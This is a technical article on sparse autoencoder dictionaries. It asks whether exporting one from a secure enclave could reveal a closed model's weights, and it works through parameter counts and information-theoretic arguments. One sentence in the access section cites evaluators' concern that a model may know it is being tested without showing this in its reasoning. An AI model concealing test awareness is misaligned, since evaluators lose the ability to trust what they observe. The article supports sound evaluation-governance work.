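# What a sparse autoencoder dictionary reveals about a model's weights

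## Sparse autoencoders and the weights behind the activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything to a person. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognizable meaning. For example, OpenAI's researchers found one in GPT-4 associated with phrases about people or things being flawed.

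A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be larger than the model layer it describes. For closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, this raises the question of whether releasing a dictionary also reveals the layer's weights. The answer depends on how the dictionary is trained and how it relates to those weights.

### Weights and activations

The weights of a language model are the numbers it learns during training. A large model has billions of them, arranged in matrices, and once training ends they stay the same whatever text the model processes. The activations are the vectors the model computes as it processes a particular text to make a prediction. They differ from text to text and are lost afterwards unless someone records them.

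The language models discussed here are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in the embedding, a table that is part of the model's weights. From then on, each token has a running vector of fixed width d, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feedforward part, called the MLP.

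Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both parts in the same terms. A part "reads" the stream by multiplying it with a matrix of weights, does its own computation, and "writes" by multiplying the result with another matrix and adding the product back to the stream. Since every part only adds, the stream at any depth is a plain sum. For the token at position i, after block ℓ:

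$$x_i^{(\ell)} = e(t_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Here e(t_i) is the token's embedding, and a and m are what the attention and MLP of block k added at that position.

The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a larger set of neurons (typically four times d, according to Elhage and colleagues), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to width d. Tokens affect one another in the attention part, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a value vector W_V x_j for every token j it can attend to, mixes these vectors, and multiplies the mixture by a matrix W_O to get a vector of width d, which it adds to the stream. The head uses two more weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, to compute the mixing proportions from the tokens' streams.

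An activation at block ℓ depends only on the text up to that token and all the weights before that point in the model. Changing one weight in block 3 generally shifts every later activation a little, on every text, while changing one in block 20 has no effect on the activations in block 10 for the same text. The dependence on the earlier weights is very complicated because each nonlinear step works on the output of the one before it.

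### What the autoencoder does

The residual stream seems to carry many more signals than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with 50 blocks, where the neurons that have written to the stream by block 25 outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. A common hypothesis is that this works because few signals are present at once, so each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a much larger set. An SAE is an attempt to find that larger set.

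It has two halves. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation x and produces M numbers, one for each latent (hidden unit) of the SAE, with M much larger than the width of x. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none negative. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec and a vector as wide as x. Together, these columns form the dictionary. The decoder reconstructs x by multiplying each active latent's direction by that latent's number, its strength, then summing the results and adding a constant vector b_dec. During training, Lieberum and colleagues rescaled every column to length one after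 each update, so that only the latents carry information about strength.

Training adjusts both halves to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of active latents. Earlier SAEs penalized the summed strength of the latents instead of their number. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty and kept only the k largest latents for each activation.

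Some pressure of this kind is necessary. With no limit on active latents, an SAE with two latents per dimension (one for the positive and one for the negative side of each axis) could copy any activation perfectly without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could also reconstruct perfectly, by covering the whole space with directions. That dictionary would be just as uninformative. The interesting dictionaries lie between these extremes, where the SAE has to use patterns that recur in the activations.

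An invented two-dimensional example has three latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of the encoder are the same three vectors, all the constants are zero, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty is λ = 0.1 per active latent.

| Activation x | Encoder output before σ | Latents f(x) | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, −1.8 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 + 0.1 |
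| (3, 2) | 3, 2, −3.4 | 3, 2, 0 | (3, 2) | 0 + 0.2 |
| (−3, −4) | −3, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 + 0.1 |
| (3, −1) | 3, −1, −1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 + 0.1 |

The autoencoder reconstructs the first three activations exactly, using one or two latents for each, but not the fourth, (3, −1). The dictionary can represent that point exactly as 3.75 d₁ + 1.25 d₃, but this encoder does not produce those coefficients. If points like (3, −1) were common in the data, training would change the encoder, the directions, or both until the average loss fell, but if they were rare, it would mostly leave them badly reconstructed.

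This toy SAE consists of 17 numbers, and training would set all of them based on where the points lie. The example didn't specify a model that produced the points because training doesn't need one. Likewise, the real loss above contains x but none of the language model's weights. But in a language model, the weights and the text together determine where the points lie, so the weights affect the dictionary indirectly, which causes most of the difficulty in using the dictionary to learn about them.

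SAEs are usually trained only on activations, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made an exception in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for the Gemma 3 models. They further trained a few of their finished SAEs on a loss that also measures how much the reconstruction disturbs the model's predictions. This required sending the training signal back through the language model, so the weights that come after the recorded activations also directly influence those SAEs.

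### Three places to listen in

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, called its site. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each block they covered, and McDougall and colleagues kept the same three sites.

- **Attention output.** The outputs of all the heads, laid end to end, before W_O multiplies them. The width of this vector is the number of heads times the width of each, which need not equal d.
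- **MLP output.** The vector that the MLP is about to add to the stream. In Gemma models a normalization step, which rescales the vector, comes between the MLP's last matrix and the addition, and the site lies after that step.
- **Residual stream.** The running sum itself, after the MLP has written to it.

The weights closest to a dictionary direction depend on the activation site. At the attention site, the direction is an input to W_O. At the MLP site, it is a direction in the output of the MLP's last matrix, after only the rescaling. At the residual site, the activations sum the contributions of the embedding and every block so far, so no single matrix stands out as the source.

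When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the true activations with SAE reconstructions, the model's predictions suffered consistently more at the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs, although the SAEs left roughly comparable shares of the variance unexplained at all three sites. They guess that this is because earlier layers affect all later ones through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of the sum that makes up the stream.

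Both suites also include transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas a plain SAE only learns to reconstruct the activations it receives. Since a transcoder is trained to imitate a layer, it would be unsurprising if it revealed much of what the layer does.

### Who needs to know

None of this is a security matter for Gemma, since anyone can download the weights. It becomes one when outsiders want to study the internals of a closed model, as they increasingly do. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that external evaluators need this access because a model may be aware that it is being tested without showing it in its written reasoning. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British think tank RUSI, name leakage of intellectual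 property and reverse engineering among the companies' core concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for infrastructure that permits thorough evaluation while protecting intellectual property.

One way to build it is with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave also signs a fingerprint of its software so that outsiders can check what is running. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential prompts. Code ran only after both Google and the evaluator approved it. The pilot's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

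That pilot dealt with a model's answers, but other designs give access to its internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe work by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which ran a model of about 744 billion parameters in an enclave with tools that copy out its activations. (Their company supplied the enclave platform, so their account is not independent.) The encryption made such runs 33 to 38 percent slower, which is tolerable for research. The design puts controls on any data that leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise proposes a governed export channel meant to limit how much of a model anyone could extract, though according to the paper, the tools for examining a model's internals still need to be built and tested.

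A researcher who can record activations inside an enclave can train an SAE there, and will then want to export the dictionary, which someone has to approve. Hurel and colleagues list activations and weights as separate items, with selected activations available at a middle level of access and the full weights only at the highest. A dictionary is a file of trained parameters, like weights, but it is derived from activations, so it fits neither item well. It reveals at least the width of the site, because each direction has that many entries, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard even the size of a model's weights as highly sensitive. The approver has to judge whether the dictionary reveals anything more.

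On 6 June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* that it had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues report that they trained it on 40 billion tokens, using residual stream activations from five sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI released a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old model with public weights. For GPT-4 it did not list the autoencoder, only a feature visualizer, which is a web page showing the texts that activate a given latent.

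The announcement gives no reason for the difference. Concern about exposing the weights could explain it, but the size of the file or a wish to keep GPT-4's width private would explain it just as well, so the case isn't evidence that a dictionary leaks weights. It does show that developers actually choose between publishing a dictionary and publishing only pictures of it.

Making that choice well requires knowing how many numbers a dictionary holds compared with the layer it describes, and whether a larger file must contain more information about the weights. It also depends on whether the learned directions reflect the weights themselves or only the distribution of activations. Firing rates, average strengths or covariances may also be exported from the enclave with the dictionary, and these could make it possible to compute weights that the directions alone don't determine.

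## Parameter counts of dictionaries and of the layers they decode

The size of a sparse autoencoder depends on two quantities, the width d of the activations and the number of latents M. The encoder matrix has one row of d numbers for each latent, and the decoder matrix has one column of d numbers for each latent. The constants add M numbers in b_enc and d in b_dec. The SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues also have a learned threshold for each latent, below which its value becomes zero. This gives

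$$P_{\text{SAE}} = 2Md + 2M + d \approx 2Md$$

Counting only the encoder and decoder matrices gives a close estimate of a dictionary's parameter count. With M = 16,384 latents and a width of d = 2,304, the two matrices hold 75,497,472 parameters, and everything else adds 35,072, or less than 0.05 percent. Each matrix holds Md parameters, so a developer who released the dictionary without its encoder would release about half as many numbers.

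The textbook transformer block is just as easy to count. Taken over all heads, each of the four attention matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O) has d rows and d columns, which makes 4d² parameters. The MLP has one matrix from width d to 4d and another back again, which makes 8d². The block therefore has about 12d² parameters, and an SAE has more than its block when

$$2Md > 12d^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M > 6d$$

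An SAE has M/(6d) times as many parameters as a textbook block, so the ratio depends only on M/d, the number of latents per dimension. An SAE with 16 latents per dimension is 2.7 times the size of the block, and one with 32 is 5.3 times. The decoder alone has more parameters than the block when Md > 12d², or M > 12d.

### Counting real blocks

Recent models differ from the textbook block in two ways that have partly offsetting effects on parameter count. Many use a gated MLP, which has three matrices. Two of them read the stream, the model applies a nonlinear function to one of the results and multiplies it by the other neuron by neuron, and the third matrix writes back to the stream. Many also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same W_K and W_V, so those two matrices shrink.

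Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives enough detail to count the parameters in a block of its smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 blocks and a width of 2,304. Each block has 8 attention heads of width 256 that share 4 sets of keys and values.

| Part of the block | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 2,304 × 2,048 | 4,718,592 |
| W_K and W_V | 2,304 × 1,024 each | 4,718,592 |
| W_O | 2,048 × 2,304 | 4,718,592 |
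| Three MLP matrices | 2,304 × 9,216 each | 63,700,992 |
| Four normalization steps | 2,304 each | 9,216 |
| Whole block | | 77,865,984 |

Twenty-six such blocks and one final normalization step have 2,024,517,888 parameters in total, the same number that *Gemma 2* reports for the model's non-embedding parameters.

The check is worth doing because the same report lists a "feedforward dim" of 18,432, twice the 9,216 used here. If all three matrices used 18,432, the model would have about 3.7 billion non-embedding parameters, which is far too many. 18,432 is apparently the combined width of the two reading matrices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of which model components matter for a given task, supports this interpretation because it counts 239,616 MLP neurons in the model, or 9,216 per block.

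A Gemma 2 2B block thus has 14.7d² parameters instead of 12d², and an SAE needs about 16,900 latents, or 7.3 per dimension, to match it. The narrowest SAEs in the Gemma Scope suite have 16,384 latents, so they have slightly fewer parameters than the block. The 6d rule would put the crossover at 13,824 latents, which would make these SAEs larger than the block. The rule is accurate enough for an SAE with 32 latents per dimension, but not for one this close to the crossover.

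The other models need similar checks:

- **Llama 3 8B.** *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a width of 4,096, an MLP of 14,336 neurons, and 8 sets of keys and values for 32 heads. With a gated MLP, that makes 218 million parameters per block. Adding up 32 blocks, the embedding and the output matrix gives 8.03 billion, the same total that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for Llama 3.1 8B.
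- **Gemma 3 27B.** *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 25,600 million parameters outside the embedding and the vision encoder. The model's public configuration has 62 blocks, so each holds about 413 million. The configuration gives a width of 5,376, which fits the reported 1,416 million embedding parameters to within half a percent, at one vector for each of about 262,000 vocabulary entries.
- **Qwen3-8B.** This model has the same width as Llama 3 8B but a narrower MLP, with 12,288 neurons. Its blocks come to 193 million parameters, or 11.5d², slightly below the textbook count.

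The next table compares these blocks with SAEs of various widths, all of which read the residual stream. The ratios are calculated from the published configurations and do not appear in the papers.

| Model | Parameters per block | Latents M | M/d | SAE parameters | SAE ÷ block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 million | 16,384 | 7.1 | 75.5 million | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 million | 73,728 | 32 | 340 million | 4.4 |
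| Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 million | 1,048,576 | 455 | 4.83 billion | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 193 million | 65,536 | 16 | 537 million | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 218 million | 131,072 | 32 | 1.07 billion | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 413 million | 16,384 | 3.0 | 176 million | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 413 million | 262,144 | 49 | 2.82 billion | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 413 million | 1,048,576 | 195 | 11.3 billion | 27 |

All of these SAEs exist except the one with 73,728 latents, which is 32 times the width of Gemma 2 2B. The nearest real SAE has 65,536 latents and is 3.9 times the size of the block. The Llama row is the wider of the two sizes in Llama Scope, an open suite for Llama 3.1 8B, and the Qwen row is from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from Alibaba's Qwen Team.

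Gemma 2 2B has 2.61 billion parameters including its embedding, so a single SAE with a million latents is almost twice as large as the model. The SAE's decoder alone has 2.42 billion parameters, more than all 26 of the model's blocks combined.

At a fixed number of latents, the ratio of SAE parameters to block parameters falls as models get wider, because the SAE grows with the model's width d and the block grows with d². An SAE with 16,384 latents has about as many parameters as a block in Gemma 2 2B and less than half as many as one in Gemma 3 27B. But the number of latents may not stay fixed. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger language models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error.

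The crossover rule fails for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per block and uses 8 for each token. Its width is only 2,048, but each block has about 620 million parameters, or roughly 149d². The widest SAEs that *Qwen-Scope* provides for it have 64 latents per dimension and 537 million parameters. By the rule they should be more than ten times the size of the block, but they are slightly smaller. They are about nine times the size of the part of the block that processes any one token, which has some 57 million parameters. The full block is the better comparison here because different tokens go to different experts, so all the experts affect the SAE's training data.

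### Sublayer, block, or everything upstream

Dividing an SAE's parameter count by the block's is natural when the SAE is described as decoding a layer, but it isn't the only choice. For an SAE on MLP outputs, one might compare its size with that of the whole MLP, or only with that of the MLP's last matrix. For an SAE on the residual stream, there is a good case for counting every weight that affects the activations, including the embedding and all the blocks up to the point where the SAE is applied.

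In a textbook transformer with V vocabulary entries, the weights upstream of a site after ℓ blocks number about 12ℓd² + Vd. An SAE has more parameters than that when

$$M > 6\ell d + \frac{V}{2}$$

The second term can be large. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,128 entries, so an SAE needs 128,064 latents to have as many parameters as the embedding.

Lieberum and colleagues trained their most complete range of SAEs for this model at layer 12. They number layers from zero, so this site is the residual stream after the thirteenth of the 26 blocks. The first 13 blocks hold 1.01 billion parameters and the embedding holds 0.59 billion, for a total of 1.60 billion upstream weights. Gemma 2 reuses the embedding as its output matrix, so this total includes both. All ratios below are for SAEs at that site.

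| Weights in the denominator | Size | 16,384 latents | 73,728 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last matrix of the MLP | 21.2 million | 3.6 | 16 | 228 |
| Whole MLP | 63.7 million | 1.2 | 5.3 | 76 |
| Whole block | 77.9 million | 0.97 | 4.4 | 62 |
| Everything upstream | 1.60 billion | 0.05 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| Whole model | 2.61 billion | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.8 |

The SAE with 73,728 latents is over four times the size of its block but only about a fifth the size of the weights that produced its training data. Both figures are correct, so a developer worried about leakage could cite the first, while a researcher seeking permission to export the dictionary could cite the second.

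For the residual stream, the upstream count is the more defensible of the two. The stream after block 13 sums the contributions of the embedding and all 13 blocks, so counting only the last block leaves out most of the weights that shaped it. The same objection applies less strongly to sublayers. The MLP's last matrix directly shapes the MLP's output, but the neuron values it multiplies depend on everything earlier in the model.

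Some SAEs still have more parameters than the weights upstream of them. At layer 12 the SAEs range from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, each width double the last. The SAE with 262,144 latents has 1.21 billion parameters, fewer than the upstream weights, but the next has 2.42 billion, which is more. The two counts would be equal at about 348,000 latents. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, M, so the SAE grows 64-fold across this range while the language model, and hence the set of weights that anyone might want to protect, stays the same.

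At the attention site, the combined width of the heads replaces d in the formula. That width is 2,048 in Gemma 2 2B, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has 67 million parameters there. This is slightly fewer than at the residual stream, but nearly five times as many as in the layer's attention weights and 14 times as many as in W_O.

### Whole suites

Developers often publish SAEs for every layer of a model at once, and together these can have far more parameters than the whole model. Gemma Scope covers all three sites in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 blocks with SAEs of 65,536 latents. One complete set has 22.7 billion parameters, 8.7 times as many as the model.

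Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope has "hundreds of billions" of SAE parameters, in more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Counting one SAE for each combination of model, site, layer and width they list gives about 220 billion parameters. But they released over 2,000 SAEs, because they trained several for each combination with different numbers of active latents. If the extra versions are spread evenly across the combinations, the full release has roughly a trillion parameters.

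In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team announced that Gemma Scope 2 has over 1 trillion trained parameters in total and is, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. This total isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the suite includes transcoders for every layer, some of which have an additional matrix that maps the MLP's input straight to its output. It also includes two kinds of models that span several layers: crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents, and cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several MLPs.

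These multi-layer models need many parameters. An SAE latent needs two vectors of width d, one to read and one to write. In the suite's crosscoders, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and any later one in the set. With four layers in the set, a latent that reads from the first needs five vectors. McDougall and colleagues note that the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

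The plain SAEs alone have more than a trillion parameters. For Gemma 3 27B, the suite includes SAEs with 16,384 and 262,144 latents at every layer, each at two levels of sparsity. At just the residual and MLP-output sites, these have about 743 billion parameters. Each also has a version for the chat-tuned model, which brings the total to about 1.5 trillion before counting attention outputs, transcoders or the four smaller models. The announced figure is evidently a minimum, or else it leaves out some of the variants.

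Two suites that Alibaba's researchers described in 2026 are smaller. *Qwen-Scope*, from May, has 14 groups of SAEs covering the residual stream at every layer of seven models. The SAEs have about 253 billion parameters in total, calculated from their published widths and layer counts. Those for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest dense model, account for 107 billion. In June, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, described a suite for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models and promised to release its weights. It covers all three sites in the two smaller models but only the first nine residual-stream layers of Qwen3-8B, and has about 70 billion parameters.

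### GPT-4 as a function of its width

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many parameters its 16-million-latent SAE has. Gao and colleagues use an M × d encoder matrix, a d × M decoder matrix and a single constant vector of width d, where M is the number of latents and d is the width of the model. With M = 16 million, this is about 32 million × d parameters, half of them in the decoder.

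Some of these parameters belong to dead latents, which have stopped activating but whose rows and columns still take up space in the file. Gao and colleagues define a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They report that 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, which leaves about 30 million × d parameters attached to live ones. The dead share was far larger in an SAE they mention by Templeton and colleagues, where only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

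The SAE is almost certainly larger than one block of GPT-4, even though d is unknown. A textbook block would have as many parameters as the SAE only at a width of about 2.7 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a width of 16,384 for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. GPT-4's blocks may not follow the textbook pattern, but even if they had as many parameters relative to d² as those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the width would have to exceed 200,000 for a block to match the SAE. Comparing the SAE with all the weights upstream of its site, five sixths of the way through the model, would require knowing both the width and the number of blocks.

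## Why a larger file need not hold more information about the weights

At 16 bits per number, an SAE with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B takes up about 680 megabytes, while the block it decodes takes up 156. The larger file need not contain the smaller one in any form, because a file's size only limits how much information it can hold. We need three more quantities to work out whether any of that information is about the weights.

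### Four quantities

- **Storage capacity** is the number of bits in the file, which is the number of parameters times the bits used for each.
- **Description length** is the number of bits in the shortest set of instructions that would reproduce the file exactly. No general method can compute it, but any compression program gives an upper limit.
- **Mutual information** is the number of bits by which reading the dictionary D reduces a reader's uncertainty about the weights W.
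- **Identifiability** applies to one weight quantity at a time. A quantity is identifiable from the dictionary if all weights consistent with the dictionary agree on it.

The formula for mutual information is

$$I(W;D) = H(W) - H(W \mid D)$$

H(W), the entropy of the weights, is the average number of bits needed to specify them to someone who doesn't have them. H(W | D) is the average number still needed after that person reads the dictionary. Using the formula requires treating the weights as a random draw from all the models that person considers possible.

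Measuring how much information a file holds about the weights also requires a stated precision. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one number could encode every weight of a model by interleaving their digits. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information, and N 16-bit weights have an entropy of at most 16N bits. The calculations below use 16-bit precision.

The four quantities differ even in a small example. A hypothetical layer has two weights, w₁ and w₂, each independently and equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Together they have 4 bits of entropy.

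| File | Capacity | Description length | Mutual information | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | 1,000 bits | a short instruction | 0 | nothing |
| 1,000 coin flips | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | 0 | nothing |
| w₁, copied 500 times | 1,000 bits | 2 bits and a short instruction | 2 bits | w₁ |
| Remainder of (w₁ + w₂) ÷ 4, copied 500 times | 1,000 bits | 2 bits and a short instruction | 2 bits | the remainder, but neither weight |
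| w₁ and w₂, once each | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | both weights |

The copies of w₁ and the copies of the remainder have the same capacity, description length and mutual information, but only the copies of w₁ determine a weight. The remainder leaves four equally likely values for each weight. Only the smallest file in the table determines the whole layer.

### The size argument

The worry about large dictionaries can be written as an argument with two premises:

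1. The dictionary has more numbers than the layer has weights.
2. More numbers than unknowns are enough to fix the unknowns.
3. Therefore the dictionary gives the layer away.

For the SAE with 73,728 latents, the first premise is true if "the layer" means a single block, but false if it means all the weights upstream of the site, which are the actual unknowns.

The second premise comes from school algebra, where two independent equations fix two unknowns. It fails if the equations repeat one another. For example, w₁ + w₂ = 5, 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 and 3w₁ + 3w₂ = 15 give three numbers for two unknowns, but w₁ could still be anything. The premise also fails if the numbers depend on something other than the unknowns, as the results of coin flips do. Judging the argument therefore requires looking at how training turns weights into a dictionary.

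### What training can pass on

The weights and the texts together produce the activations A. Training then computes the dictionary from those activations and a random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values and the order of the data. The seed has nothing to do with the weights, so for any fixed collection of texts

$$I(W;D) \le I(W;A)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Once the activations are recorded, no further processing can add information about the weights that produced them. Doubling the number of latents doubles the size of the file but leaves the right-hand side unchanged. (The few SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained further on the model's predictions need a longer right-hand side.)

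The entropy of the weights also limits how much information about them the file can hold. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE with 1,048,576 latents has a capacity of 77 billion bits, but the 1.60 billion upstream weights have an entropy of at most 26 billion bits. So at least about two thirds of the file's capacity can't be information about those weights, however training works.

Some of the remainder comes from the seed, usually a short number that a pseudorandom generator stretches into millions of starting values. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good generator's output has only as much entropy as the seed, but looks almost completely random to anyone with realistic computing power who doesn't have the seed. The dictionary therefore appears to contain a great many random bits that carry no information about the weights.

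The inequality gives only an upper limit, which may be high. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens. Those activations contain about 1,250 times as many numbers as the SAE has parameters, and a collection that large could reveal a great deal about the weights upstream.

The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Finzi and colleagues argue that processing can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. A pattern may be present in raw data but take too much computation to find. Training an SAE is a long search for recurring patterns, so the dictionary could make some facts about the weights easier to work out than they would be from the activations. It still can't contain any facts about the weights that the activations lack.

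### Why counting cannot clear a dictionary

A dictionary may still reveal a model's weights, even though its size doesn't prove that it does. A theorem of the mathematician Hassler Whitney implies that a generic smooth map from n unknowns to more than 2n numbers is one-to-one, so no two settings of the unknowns give the same numbers. "Generic" means that if a particular map does have such coincidences, an arbitrarily small adjustment can remove them.

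The factor of two comes from comparing pairs of weight settings. If a map F outputs m numbers, then F(w) = F(w′) is a system of m equations in 2n unknowns, n from each setting. When m is larger than 2n, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no solution except w = w′.

With a single unknown, the map's outputs form a curve. In the plane, the curve may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small change to the map moves the crossing without removing it. Two coordinates are still nearly enough, since they determine the unknown everywhere except at the crossing. In three dimensions, almost any small change to the map separates the two strands.

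For the weights upstream of layer 12, an SAE reaches the threshold of 2n numbers at about 696,000 latents, so the SAE with 1,048,576 latents is above it. If training with a fixed seed and fixed texts were a generic smooth map, that dictionary would correspond to exactly one setting of the upstream weights, and someone with unlimited precision and computing time could recover that setting. Smaller dictionaries might also determine the weights, because 2n numbers are enough to guarantee that a generic map is one-to-one but aren't always necessary. A plain copy of the weights, for example, takes only n numbers.

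Training isn't a generic map from weights to dictionary, however, because some changes to the weights, called weight symmetries, leave every output of the model unchanged. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the MLP's output. The activations at all three sites stay the same, and so does any dictionary trained on them (apart from rounding). Adding latents will not separate the two versions of the weights. A slightly different map could separate them in principle, but training uses only the activations, so it can't depend on the order of the neurons.

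A would-be copier loses almost no information to this symmetry. A block of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and specifying their order takes about 108,000 bits, less than 0.01 percent of the 1.25 billion bits that the block occupies. The copier can't identify any neuron's position in the matrix from the activations, but nearly all the mutual information could survive, and a copy with its neurons in another order would work just as well.

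It is therefore better to ask whether a dictionary determines the weights up to their symmetries. *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning* (Dym and Gortler, 2022) proves a counterpart of Whitney's result for this case. Suppose the unknowns have r dimensions, and a suitable family of measurements is unchanged by the symmetries but can distinguish any two settings not related by a symmetry. Then 2r + 1 measurements drawn at random from the family almost always distinguish all such settings, and r + 1 are enough outside an exceptional set of lower dimension.

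One of Dym and Gortler's cases is an unordered set of points. Each measurement projects the points onto a random direction, sorts the results, and takes a random weighted sum of the sorted list. The neurons of an MLP are an unordered set because their order doesn't matter. In Gemma 2 2B, each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its 6,912 weights in the three MLP matrices. By Dym and Gortler's count, about 127 million measurements would determine the MLP up to the order of its neurons.

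The SAE with 73,728 latents holds 340 million numbers. They are not measurements of this kind, and they might not distinguish two different MLPs. But there are enough of them that they could, so a developer who wants to show that they don't needs an argument about what training does to the weights.

A one-to-one map may still be useless to an attacker. Two models whose weights differ slightly could give dictionaries that are identical once rounded to 16 bits. Inverting the map could also be far harder than computing it. Cryptography depends on functions believed to have this property, and Finzi and colleagues assume in several of their proofs that such functions exist. But nobody designed SAE training to be hard to invert, so relying on this for protection would be rash. If the seed, the texts and the training code were published, an attacker with a candidate set of weights could easily test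 it without inverting the map, by training an SAE on those weights and checking whether the same dictionary came out.

### Two dictionaries of the same size

The size of a file indicates little about how much information it holds about the model's weights. Two hypothetical decoders illustrate this. Each has 73,728 directions of width 2,304, or 170 million numbers, and could replace the trained decoder.

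Suppose someone fills the first decoder with random directions from a pseudorandom generator. Apart from the width of the site, which any decoder reveals, its mutual information with the weights is zero. A line of code and a seed would reproduce it. (Researchers have also tested SAEs whose decoders stay random, but the encoders of those SAEs still learn from activations.)

To build the second decoder, someone records the model's activations on 73,728 known texts, rescales each to length one, and stores it as a column. Each column gives the direction of the model's response to a known input, so each puts 2,303 conditions on the upstream weights. How useful these conditions are depends on the site. If the site comes right after the embedding, before any block, and each text is a single token, the columns are those tokens' embedding vectors without their lengths, so the file is a large piece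 of the model's weights.

Deeper in the model, each column depends on all the upstream weights through many nonlinear steps. At layer 12 the file has room for only about a tenth of the bits that the upstream weights occupy, so it can't determine them all, though it still constrains them. It would constrain them less if the texts were secret, because the reader would know only that each column came from some text.

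The size of a trained decoder doesn't indicate which of these two it resembles more. Someone could also hide data in a large file, but that is separate from what ordinary training puts there.

### Bits per weight

Compression gives the most direct estimate of how many bits a weight needs. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the power of two that sets the rough size) and 7 for the remaining digits. The sign and digits are close to random, but a few exponents occur far more often than the others. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur at all, and presents a method that shrinks models to about 70 percent of their size without changing any weight.

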